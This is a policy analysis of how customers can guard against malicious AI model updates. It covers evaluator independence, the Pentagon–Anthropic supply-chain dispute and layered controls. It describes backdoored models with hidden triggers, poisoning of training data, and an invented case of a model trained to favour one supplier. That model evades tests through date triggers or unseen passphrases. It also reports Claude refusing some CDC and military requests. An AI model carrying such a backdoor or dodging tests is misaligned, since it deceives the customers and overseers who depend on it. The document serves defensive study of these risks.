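One of Apollo's conditions matters particularly for insider attacks. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Suppose an engineer at the ministry's vendor told an evaluator that an executive had ordered her to skip a test. Under the same condition, the company could keep her account out of the report by refusing to confirm it, unless the evaluator found other proof.

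None of the evaluation scopes described here explicitly includes hidden loyalties, though some could lead evaluators to one. Apollo is investigating whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to control them, and its access to training data might expose poisoned examples. But a loyalty that the vendor's owner ordered would not subvert the company's controls, since the owner would control them too. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described embedded evaluators as assessing training processes as well as finished models. That scope is broad enough to include planted loyalties but does not require anyone to look for them.

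A larger gap is that Transluce's published terms do not mention a change of owner, and a buyer could wait for a six-week pilot to end. Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluation is voluntary, so a new owner could drop it unless a contract or law required otherwise. The ministry could ask its vendor to guarantee the evaluators' access for at least a year after any sale, and to tell customers immediately if that access ended.

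### Audits required by law

In 2028, Illinois will become the first American state to require large developers of advanced AI to have annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A developer's new owner could not cancel these audits just because it disliked the auditor.

A model can change overnight, so a hostile owner who took control just after an annual audit might have almost a year before the next one. Auditors who mainly check whether a company followed its own safety framework may also never look for a hidden loyalty that the framework doesn't mention. The ministry would be better protected by a rule that a sale automatically triggers an audit by an auditor the new owner did not choose.

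### Rubber-stamping and capture

Committee approval can become a formality. After approving 50 harmless updates, members may stop reading the evidence for the next one, particularly if refusing would cost the vendor money. But outside reviewers sometimes disagree in public. The Huawei board withdrew its earlier assurance even though a Huawei executive was its deputy chair. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

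A vendor can test its own committee by occasionally submitting an update with a known fault, with safeguards to prevent its release. Members should also give written reasons and record what evidence they personally examined. These measures can reveal inattention, but they do not give members the courage to delay an important product on a suspicion. METR was criticizing the reasoning in a report, which is easier than stopping a launch.

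Reviewers may also grow too close to the company they review. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR isn't one, because it has too few staff and strong social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed the social ties, and that it shares a research centre with some AI company employees. A month after Gyges wrote, Anthropic announced that METR has the right to publish without a veto, which answers part of the criticism but doesn't settle who could end the arrangement.

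Outside evaluators can also be acquired. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Anthropic is in early discussions about evaluation with Hugging Face, which Nvidia has agreed to buy. A contract with an evaluator should therefore cover changes in the evaluator's ownership as well as the vendor's.

Fixed terms for evaluators, funding from several customers or a regulator, and a waiting period before evaluators can take jobs at the vendor would all reduce the vendor's influence over them. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and such "cool off periods". But few people have the skills for this work, and many of them have colleagues, friends or future employers at the companies they would be investigating. Stricter rules on independence would leave even fewer people eligible to do it.

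### Ignorance and delay

Five honest people can approve a backdoored model if none of them knows about the backdoor. If the vendor prepares all their evidence, they may learn only what the attacker wants them to. In its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR drew its non-public evidence from the company's existing documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. That can work well with an honest company, but a hostile owner could falsify the documents and coach the employees.

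Reviewers need to choose their own samples from the original records and speak to staff in private. They also need access before the model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version misses risks that arise earlier, and that outsiders have to examine a company's monitoring and procedures as well as its models.

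The voting rule can also let a release go ahead after a member has found a problem. Suppose each of five honest reviewers has a 10% chance of spotting a backdoor, independently of the others. If stopping a release takes three votes, they will stop the backdoored release less than 1% of the time. If any one of them can pause it for investigation, the chance of a pause is 41%. A compromised member could abuse that right, so a pause should expire after a few days unless the others extend it. If nothing in the evidence points to the backdoor, each reviewer's chance of spotting it may be close to zero, and the right to pause adds very little.

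Delaying an update for review is also a security risk, because customers may be running a version with a known flaw while a committee considers it. One answer is to let staff act quickly in ways that add nothing new, such as switching off a feature or returning to an approved version. Two people could approve the release of a new repair, provided its scope is narrow and there is a deadline for full review.

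Outside evaluators face delays as well. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. If the vendor is honest, this delay keeps attackers from exploiting a flaw before customers have the fix. A hostile owner could use it to remove a backdoor, destroy the records and present the incident as an ordinary bug. Evaluators could keep their own copies of the evidence and warn affected customers confidentially, if their contract allowed it. They would still have to decide whether the vendor was careless and needed time, or was hostile and should get none.

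## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over control of model updates

In March 2026, after a dispute over what the military could use Claude for, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Nobody had bought the company or shown that its staff had tampered with a model. Anthropic sued, and two courts had to consider how much control a vendor keeps over a model it has delivered, and whether control over the next version is a reason to exclude the vendor. Neither court found that Anthropic had sent or planned a malicious update, so the case is evidence only about how customers and judges handle distrust of a vendor.

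### How the dispute began

According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic's terms forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose a target and launch a strike by itself.

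In autumn 2025, Pentagon officials asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with surveillance. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

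Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he formalised on 3 March. Officials then had 180 days to remove Claude from Pentagon systems.

A foreign customer such as the health ministry might worry more about Hegseth's other threat. He wanted new terms for the Pentagon's own use and did not ask Anthropic to alter anyone else's model. But a vendor that gives in to such pressure once may find it harder to resist a worse demand later.

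### What the government feared

The government's case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought the military had crossed one of its red lines. He argued that the Pentagon would be running a black box that "could contain hidden biases or backdoors", and that Claude might "drift", or get worse, as Anthropic introduced new data. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that he also cited the company's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights".

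Michael also pointed out that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. He feared that Anthropic might make its software stop working. According to media reports that Anthropic gave the court, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

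Michael also claimed that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operational decisions. He later said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans. That would have been awkward in wartime, but the proposal only required the Pentagon to ask permission and gave Anthropic no technical means of stopping the model.

Government lawyers referred repeatedly to a third episode. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Judge Lin found no sign that the CDC suspected malice.

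The government's account of the danger changed during the case. On 17 March, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from model updates. By the summer, government lawyers were calling the threat "model poisoning" and telling the court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's true concern.

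### Who controlled the model

Anthropic replied that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Its chief science officer and its head of public-sector business described the arrangements in declarations to the court. The table reconstructs those arrangements from Judge Lin's findings.

| Part of the system | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Installed model | Anthropic could not access, alter or shut it down, and it did not change by itself |
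| New versions | Anthropic trained each one and supplied it to the Pentagon or a main contractor, as a complete replacement for the old model |
| Testing before use | The Pentagon and outside cloud companies did it, and Anthropic only answered their feedback and requests |
| Decision to deploy | The Pentagon |
| Users' requests | Anthropic could not see them |
| Monitoring | A safeguard gave requests a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores, and the safeguard could not block or change an answer |
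| Limits on use | The contract set them, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them |

Most of this evidence came from Anthropic's employees, who had an interest in the outcome. But the Pentagon's staff and contractors ran these systems and could have contradicted the employees, and government lawyers did not try to do so. Michael had mentioned an audit of existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but the lawyers did not claim that it had found any. The evidence that Anthropic lacked remote access is strong for this deployment.

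The lawsuit concerned Anthropic's power to change an installed copy of its model, so the court did not need to establish who else could change one, such as an insider at the Pentagon, a contractor or a cloud company.

### Remote access and the next version

Suppose the Pentagon installs a new version of Claude in March and uses it in an operation in June. If Anthropic had remote access, it could wait until June, learn about the operation and switch the model off. Without remote access, it would have to train the harmful behaviour into the model before March and tie it to a trigger likely to occur in an operation it knew nothing about. The Pentagon's tests would also have to miss the behaviour, and officials would have to choose to install that version.

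Anthropic can still influence the next version. Government lawyers argued that the company could "preemptively and surreptitiously" change a model to reflect its own moral and policy judgements. This is technically plausible, since researchers have planted hidden behaviours with comparable triggers in laboratory models. But Anthropic would have to be willing to deceive its customer months in advance, and an open argument over contract terms is poor evidence that it is.

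Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon tested each version on prompts resembling its intended uses, and that the government offered no evidence these tests would miss a planted weakness. She was deciding which side had supported its case, so her finding does not establish that the tests would catch a well-hidden backdoor. The auditing experiments give good reason to doubt that they would.

The government could have relied more on those experiments in its argument, but they would have applied equally to its other suppliers. It conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Unlike the other suppliers, Anthropic had lost the Pentagon's trust.

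### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws at once, so Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. Both laws let officials exclude a supplier to protect national security, but they define supply-chain risk differently.

| | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
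| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court and date of ruling | Federal district court in California, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful, by two votes to one |

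In California, Judge Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacks, not at a supplier's public position on contract terms. She found no "articulable basis" to expect sabotage from Anthropic. She also doubted that officials themselves believed in the danger. Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation to say that they were "very close" to a deal, and the government was soon discussing work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

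The designation also broke the Pentagon's own rules. Officials had not explained why less drastic measures would fail, and the risk assessment came from Michael when it should have come from the under secretary for intelligence. Judge Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

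The D.C. Circuit took a different approach in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied on restrictions that Anthropic openly admits to training into Claude. These had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The argument over the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

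The majority used dictionary meanings to decide whether this counted as manipulation. They took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court. Neither definition required a bad motive. Katsas had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

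Anthropic also told this court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the Pentagon could not use AI systems that stayed "trapped in amber".

The majority also rejected the claim that the government had punished Anthropic for its views, finding that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. The two courts plainly disagreed on this point. They did not have to disagree on the meaning of supply-chain risk, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower law.

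This reasoning could apply to many vendors besides Anthropic, since vendors commonly train their models to decline some requests. It also treats an announced restriction and a secret one as the same kind of risk, although they differ greatly for a customer. The health ministry can read about an announced restriction, test for it and decide whether to buy the model. It has no such opportunity if the vendor has hidden a preference for one medicine supplier, and only the hidden preference would violate the model's integrity.

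### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and therefore covers only deliberate, deceptive subversion. In her view, Congress did not intend the 2018 law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

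Legal commentators have taken both sides. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that Congress's statements when it passed the law describe a narrower threat than the majority's dictionary definitions suggest. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticises Judge Lin's decision for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier "reserves control" over lawful military uses. Thayer had filed a brief in the appeals court supporting the government.

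Thayer has a point about reliability. A commander needs to know whether the model will carry out a lawful order, and a refusal at the wrong moment could get people killed, whatever the vendor's motives. That is a reason to choose a different product, but it does not show that the vendor is likely to commit sabotage. When a customer uses the same label for both problems, it is harder for others to tell which one the customer has found.

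On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, conflicts with earlier decisions and excuses him from giving the notice that Congress required. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree to a rehearing, based on three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings favouring the executive branch. Until the court acts, the designation under the 2018 law stays in force despite Anthropic's victory in California.

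### Freezing, testing or excluding

A customer that distrusts its vendor can keep the installed version and refuse new ones. The Pentagon was well placed to do this because its copies of Claude did not update automatically and Anthropic could not access them. Anthropic had also passed an 18-month Pentagon security vetting, and it had trained the installed versions before the dispute became serious. Those versions were therefore less likely than later ones to contain anything planted because of the dispute, though keeping them would not remove a backdoor that an insider had added earlier.

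The disadvantage of freezing a model grows as newer models appear, and a frozen copy also misses security fixes. On 7 April, five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced a project to use Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. Judge Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was deploying the model soon afterward. If those reports are right, part of the department did not wait even two months for a new model from a company its leaders had called an unacceptable threat.

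The Pentagon could instead have continued testing each new version and refused any that failed. This takes time and skilled staff, and the old version stays in service meanwhile. Testing should work fairly well for the problem that most concerned the appeals court. A model's refusals are visible, as the CDC's staff discovered, so testers who try enough realistic missions have a good chance of finding its restrictions. Testing is much less effective against the poisoning that government lawyers described in California.

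Testing is harder because military contractors had integrated Claude into their own products, each with different uses. Hegseth chose what the appeals court called a "clean break", which avoided the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every possible use by every main contractor.

Excluding the vendor is the only one of these choices that ends its influence over future versions while still letting the customer get updates, from another supplier. It doesn't protect the customer immediately. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that Hegseth required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while the Pentagon switched, and that Anthropic called this a contradiction. A customer that truly expected sabotage would want to freeze the installed version during that period.

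The financial cost depends on how widely the exclusion applies. Ending the Pentagon's own contracts would have been relatively simple, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch vendors. But Hegseth's original announcement barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, which government lawyers later admitted had no legal basis. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50% to 100% and cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Trade associations told the California court that their members faced cancelled contracts and might have to re-engineer products. After the appeals ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

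Excluding Anthropic may also make the remaining vendors less frank. Anthropic told the Pentagon what it believed Claude could not safely do, and lost the business. A competitor that saw this might not disclose its own model's limits, and the Pentagon would then know less about a product it depended on. The replacement vendor would also train every new version of its model, so the Pentagon would still have to decide how to check each one.

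## Why the controls are combined, and how they can fail together

No single check can establish that a new model version is safe, whichever vendor it comes from. Security engineers usually address this with defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that one failure does not let an attack through.

The argument for combining hashing, red-teaming and committee approval has three premises: attackers enter at different points, each control catches something the others miss, and defeating several controls is harder than defeating one. The first two are well supported. The third is weaker, because an attacker with authority over every control may be able to defeat all three as easily as one.

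### Different ways in

Attackers have used different routes in real incidents. Funnull bought the Polyfill domain, an xAI employee edited Grok's system prompt, and a thief used stolen tokens to publish a malicious release of LiteLLM in October 2026. A government review of purchases could not have stopped the LiteLLM release, nor would a stricter login check have stopped the Polyfill sale.

None of these attackers hid a behaviour in a model's weights, so the cases are weak evidence of which route an attacker would most likely use to do so. An attacker needs only one route, so if the health ministry's vendor guards its download server well but lets any researcher add training data, another check on the server does very little to prevent an attack.

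A new control can even give attackers a way in. LiteLLM believes that its earlier breach, in March 2026, began with Trivy, a tool it used to scan its software for security flaws. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that someone who controlled the filter that screens a model's requests and replies could switch it off for chosen users while the monitoring system continued to show nothing unusual.

### What each control can catch

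The table shows what each control could catch if it worked well. A blank cell means the attacker can normally avoid the control altogether.

| Attacker | Hashing | Red-teaming | Committee approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New owner | | Planted behaviour, if the owner does not choose the testers | A suspicious change, if the owner cannot dismiss the members |
| Executive | | Planted behaviour, if the executive does not choose the testers | An order to skip a check, if members can refuse it |
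| Engineer | A file swapped after approval | Planted behaviour that a test happens to trigger | Training data that nobody can explain |
| Credential thief | A file swapped after approval | | A release that no real member approved |

The hashing cells are blank for the new owner and the executive because both can have the altered model approved before anyone hashes it. The red-teaming cell is blank for the credential thief because a thief with a few hours of access will probably change the release after testing. A thief who stays long enough to poison the training data is in the same position as the engineer.

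The filled cells are possibilities, not guarantees. An engineer's backdoor may never activate during a test, as the auditing experiments showed.

The controls also depend on one another. Testing is useful only if a hash confirms that the delivered model is the one that was tested, and if someone can refuse the update when a test fails. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, similarly describes protective layers as complements, not substitutes. It notes that guardrails on an agent's actions cannot fully make up for poisoned information the agent took in earlier.

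### Three controls that each miss one attack in five

Suppose hashing, red-teaming and committee approval each miss 20% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

These numbers are invented, but the drop from 20% to 0.8% shows why layering is attractive. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example. Ten independent safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures always coincided, the risk would stay at 10%, the same as with one technique.

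The multiplication also gives too low a figure when a control cannot detect the attack. If an engineer poisons the training data before approval, the hash check misses the attack every time. The ministry still has three controls, but the share missed is now 0.2 × 0.2 × 1, or 4%, which is five times the original figure.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) reports the same pattern in a simulation with invented detection rates. Requests written to override a model's instructions succeeded 40% of the time when the model's own training was the only defense. Adding a filter on requests and another on replies cut this to 6%. But these three layers did not stop users from getting documents they had no right to see, and only a check on who could open each document helped.

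A common-cause failure, in which one event or person defeats several controls at once, does even more damage to the calculation. Suppose that in 10% of attacks, the attacker can disable all three controls. Those attacks always succeed, and 0.8% of the others do:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.008 = 0.1072, or about 10.7%.

The table compares ways to reduce this figure.

| Change to the three controls | Attacks missed |
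|---|---|
| None | 10.7% |
| Add a fourth control that the same attackers can disable | 10.1% |
| Halve each control's miss rate, from 20% to 10% | 10.1% |
| Put one existing control beyond those attackers' reach | 2.7% |

Moving one control helps so much because it gives the defender a chance of stopping attackers who previously always succeeded. In this example, moving a control is better than adding a fourth if more than about 0.8% of attacks come from people who can disable every control.

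That comparison assumes the control works equally well after the move, which may be too optimistic because outside testers often see less than the vendor's own staff. But even if the moved control missed half of all attacks, the total would be about 6.8%, well below the 10.1% from adding a fourth control inside the vendor. Nobody knows the real percentages, but the conclusion that moving a control outside the vendor can help more than adding another inside is fairly robust.

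### Controls that only look independent

During the October attack, LiteLLM told customers that the attacker "had to compromise multiple independent security controls". The company later warned that parts of its early updates were inaccurate or incomplete. Its final account describes controls that were closely connected, since one leaked key eventually got the attacker past all of them.

Controls can also fail together when nobody attacks them. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write 48 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They used 23 models and three programming languages, then ran all 48 versions on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the failures had been independent. Many of the shared errors came from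 difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions.

Combining the programs still helped. When the researchers grouped them in threes and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and about two-thirds of the groups had no failures. The bugs were accidental, whereas an attacker would look for errors that all three programs shared. But the experiment is good evidence that layers can be useful without being fully independent.

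A ministry that uses AI to test AI could have similar problems. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that when similar models write, defend and test software, the testing model may tend to miss flaws that the writing model introduces. It cites research suggesting that different models' errors become more alike as the models improve. The ministry should therefore avoid using its vendor's model to audit that vendor's next release. It should also give its testing teams different lists of suspects, because teams that use the same list will have the same gaps.

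*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes how ATLAS, a detector at the Large Hadron Collider particle accelerator near Geneva, has a dedicated safety system that can shut down equipment independently of the system that normally runs it. For the ministry, the equivalent would be a way to stop using a model without the vendor's cooperation.

### Published proposals for layered defence

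Banerjee and Aarne propose four layers for protecting AI models: securing the computers used to build and run them, auditing the training data, auditing the finished model, and monitoring and restricting the model in use. The last layer, called AI control, is designed on the assumption that the model may already be compromised. They consider all four layers underdeveloped.

They also give an example of how much one strong layer can achieve. It assumes that about 250 poisoned documents can compromise a model of any size. A filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text would then force an attacker to supply a thousand times as many, but for a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens, that would still be only 0.00029% of the training text. The filter makes the attack much more work for an outsider, but an insider who knows how to write examples that pass it avoids that work.

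The Coalition for Secure AI's guide focuses on the vendor's own process. It recommends signing each saved checkpoint and verifying the signature before the next stage of training. It also recommends keeping a protected record of where the data came from and in what proportions the vendor mixed it. The guide suggests recording how the model's software normally behaves, so that an unexpected attempt to open files or contact another computer stands out.

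Most of these measures would operate inside the vendor, where a hostile owner could interfere with them all. Two of Banerjee and Aarne's suggestions avoid this problem: the US government should organise its own red-team exercises, and agencies should buy models from several developers and have them check each other's work. A second vendor is a useful check because a hostile buyer would have to acquire or infiltrate both companies. It is less useful if both vendors built their products on the same supplier's model.

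### One malicious update in a sound process

In this invented example, the ministry runs version 5 of its vendor's model on its own servers. The vendor's new owner also owns part of Alder, a medicine supplier. The owner has staff train version 6 to favour Alder, but only in bids that carry a reference code introduced this year.

1. **Notice of the ownership change.** The contract requires the vendor to name its new owner and the owner's other businesses. The ministry sees Alder on the list.
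2. **Signed training record.** The vendor supplies hashes of its training files. A batch labelled "procurement examples" looks ordinary, and nobody questions it.
3. **Independent testing.** Testers hired by the ministry take bids from past years and swap Alder's name with those of its competitors. The old bids lack the new code, so version 6 treats every firm fairly.
4. **Committee decision.** The ministry's acceptance board reads the clean test report together with the notice of the sale. It permits a trial but does not let version 6 influence any contract.
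5. **Hash check.** The installer confirms that the ministry has received the file that the testers examined.
6. **Limited release.** For eight weeks, both versions compare every new bid, but purchasing staff see only version 5's answers.
7. **Monitoring.** An analyst reviews 600 comparisons involving Alder. The versions disagree on 40, and version 6 favours Alder in 30 of those. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in 450 trials. When the analyst removes the reference codes, the difference disappears.
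8. **Rollback.** The ministry removes version 6 and continues with version 5. Investigators ask for the procurement examples, and the vendor must either produce files that match its signed hashes or explain why it cannot.

The update got past the training record, the testers and the hash check. The notice of the sale made the difference by giving the board a reason to insist on a trial and showing the analyst which supplier to examine. Simply multiplying the controls' miss rates does not account for the way one control improved the others.

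Even with this process, version 6 would probably have gone into service if the owner had set its malicious behavior to start on a date after the trial, or in response to a passphrase that Alder had not yet used.

### The same update when the vendor owns every layer

In another scenario, the vendor hosts the model and runs all eight steps itself. It describes the sale in a press release that does not mention Alder. Its staff sign a training record that omits the procurement examples. Its testers use a standard script that contains no medicine bids. A committee appointed by the new owner approves version 6 that afternoon, and the vendor publishes the correct hash.

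For the limited release, the vendor picks customers who never buy medicines. Its monitoring team looks for outages and offensive replies and finds neither. The vendor then moves everyone to version 6 and retires version 5, which leaves the ministry with no earlier version to go back to.

The ministry could receive eight completed forms from either process, but in the second, nobody outside the owner's control had a chance to refuse, so asking this vendor for a ninth check would not help.

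The ministry would do better to take over one of the eight. It could save version 5's answers to several hundred bids and compare them with version 6's answers to the same bids. It could also have purchasing staff judge a random sample of new bids without seeing the model's answers. The vendor controls neither comparison, but it could still withhold the bias if it recognised a test.

### Releasing slowly and going back

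In a staged release, a few users receive an update first, and the rest receive it only if nothing goes wrong. This is already standard advice for ordinary software. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners recommend that changes to code and settings pass through defined phases before they reach customers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) introduced the same guidance by pointing to that year's CrowdStrike outage, in which a security company's faulty update crashed computers around the world. That update was an accident and failed immediately, whereas a backdoor gives much less warning.

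The first stage therefore has to last long enough for the trigger to appear. If one request in 1,000 contains it and the trial group sends 100 requests a day, the ministry needs about 30 days for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A larger trial group would reach that chance sooner but would expose more people to the harm. Running the new version alongside the old one, without acting on its answers, avoids this trade-off but uses more computing time.

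A customer can also delay updates so that others install them first. Nesbitt (2026), in *package managers need to cool down*, discusses a proposal to install new software versions only after they have been public for a minimum period. The proposal's main evidence is William Woodruff's review of ten attacks through software updates, eight of which were stopped in less than a week. LiteLLM's October release fits this pattern. The company removed it within hours, so a customer with a one-day wait would not have installed it.

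Waiting before installing an update is an easy way to guard against careless attackers, but it works poorly against an attacker who has chosen a particular victim. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that some malicious packages look normal until they reach the right target, and that a 30-day-old package is not necessarily safe. Sonatype has a commercial interest because it sells security tools, but its argument is especially relevant to AI models. If the trigger is a file name that exists only in the ministry's patient-records system, other customers could use the model for years without noticing anything.

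Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, requires a copy of that version, a machine that can still run it and staff who have practised the change. The ministry should store the old model with its hash and the system prompt and filters that match it.

Going back to an earlier version stops further harm but does not undo the harm already done. If version 6 wrote a weak login check, the check stays in the patient-records system after the model is removed. Banerjee and Aarne's fictional scenario ends with companies and agencies rewriting years of software because they cannot tell which parts a compromised model made unsafe. The ministry could limit this work by recording which version wrote each piece of code and advised on each contract. It should also replace any passwords the model could read.

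### False confidence, delay and cost

Having several controls can make people less careful. Testers may assume that the committee will notice anything they missed, while the committee assumes that the tests would have revealed any serious problem. This is a good reason not to judge a process by its number of layers, but a weaker reason to remove any, because even programs that were not fully independent did better in groups in Ron and colleagues' experiment. A practical response is for each reviewer to write down what they did not check and who could have overruled them.

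Urgent security fixes should be installed with less delay than other updates. Suppose that one update in 1,000 is malicious, that a known flaw gives attackers a 5% chance each week of breaking into the ministry's systems, and that either attack would do equal damage. Waiting a week to test the fix would avoid at most a 0.1% risk from a malicious update but leave a 5% risk of a break-in, so the ministry should install the fix without waiting. When an update only adds features, waiting is safer because it doesn't leave a known flaw unrepaired.

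An attacker can invent an emergency, so for urgent updates the ministry should keep the quick checks and postpone only the slow ones. A hash check takes seconds and a second person's approval takes minutes, while independent testing may take weeks. Until testing finishes, the ministry can keep the updated model away from patient records and purchasing decisions.

Extra controls also delay sound updates. If three reviewers can each block a release, and each independently blocks 5% of sound ones by mistake, about 14% of sound updates will be delayed. Small customers cannot afford their own red team or persuade a large vendor to change its contract. They can share testing with similar organisations, or use a version that a larger customer has already tested, provided they check that the hashes match.

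### Matching the controls to the stakes

A small clinic that uses a model to draft its newsletter does not need the ministry's process. The table suggests a version for each.

| Control | Low stakes: drafting a newsletter | High stakes: patient records and medicine purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Follow news about the vendor | Require notice of a sale and a right to keep the old version |
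| File or version | Choose a fixed version if the vendor offers one | Check hashes of the weights, system prompt, filters and serving software |
| Testing | Try a few familiar tasks | Hire independent testers and compare versions on the ministry's own work |
| Approval | One responsible person | An acceptance board that the vendor cannot appoint or dismiss |
| Release | Wait a week unless the update fixes a serious flaw | Run old and new versions side by side, then expand in stages |
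| Monitoring | A person reads each newsletter before it goes out | Staff review samples, and software flags unusual behaviour |
| Rollback | Write the newsletter by hand | Keep the old model ready and practise switching back |

The controls in the left-hand column cost almost nothing because the model can only produce output, and a person sees all of it. Customers should choose a column by what the model can reach, not by the size of their organisation. If the clinic connects the same model to its prescribing system, the clinic needs most of the controls in the right-hand column. A clinic that cannot afford them can leave the model disconnected and have staff copy in only the text the model needs.
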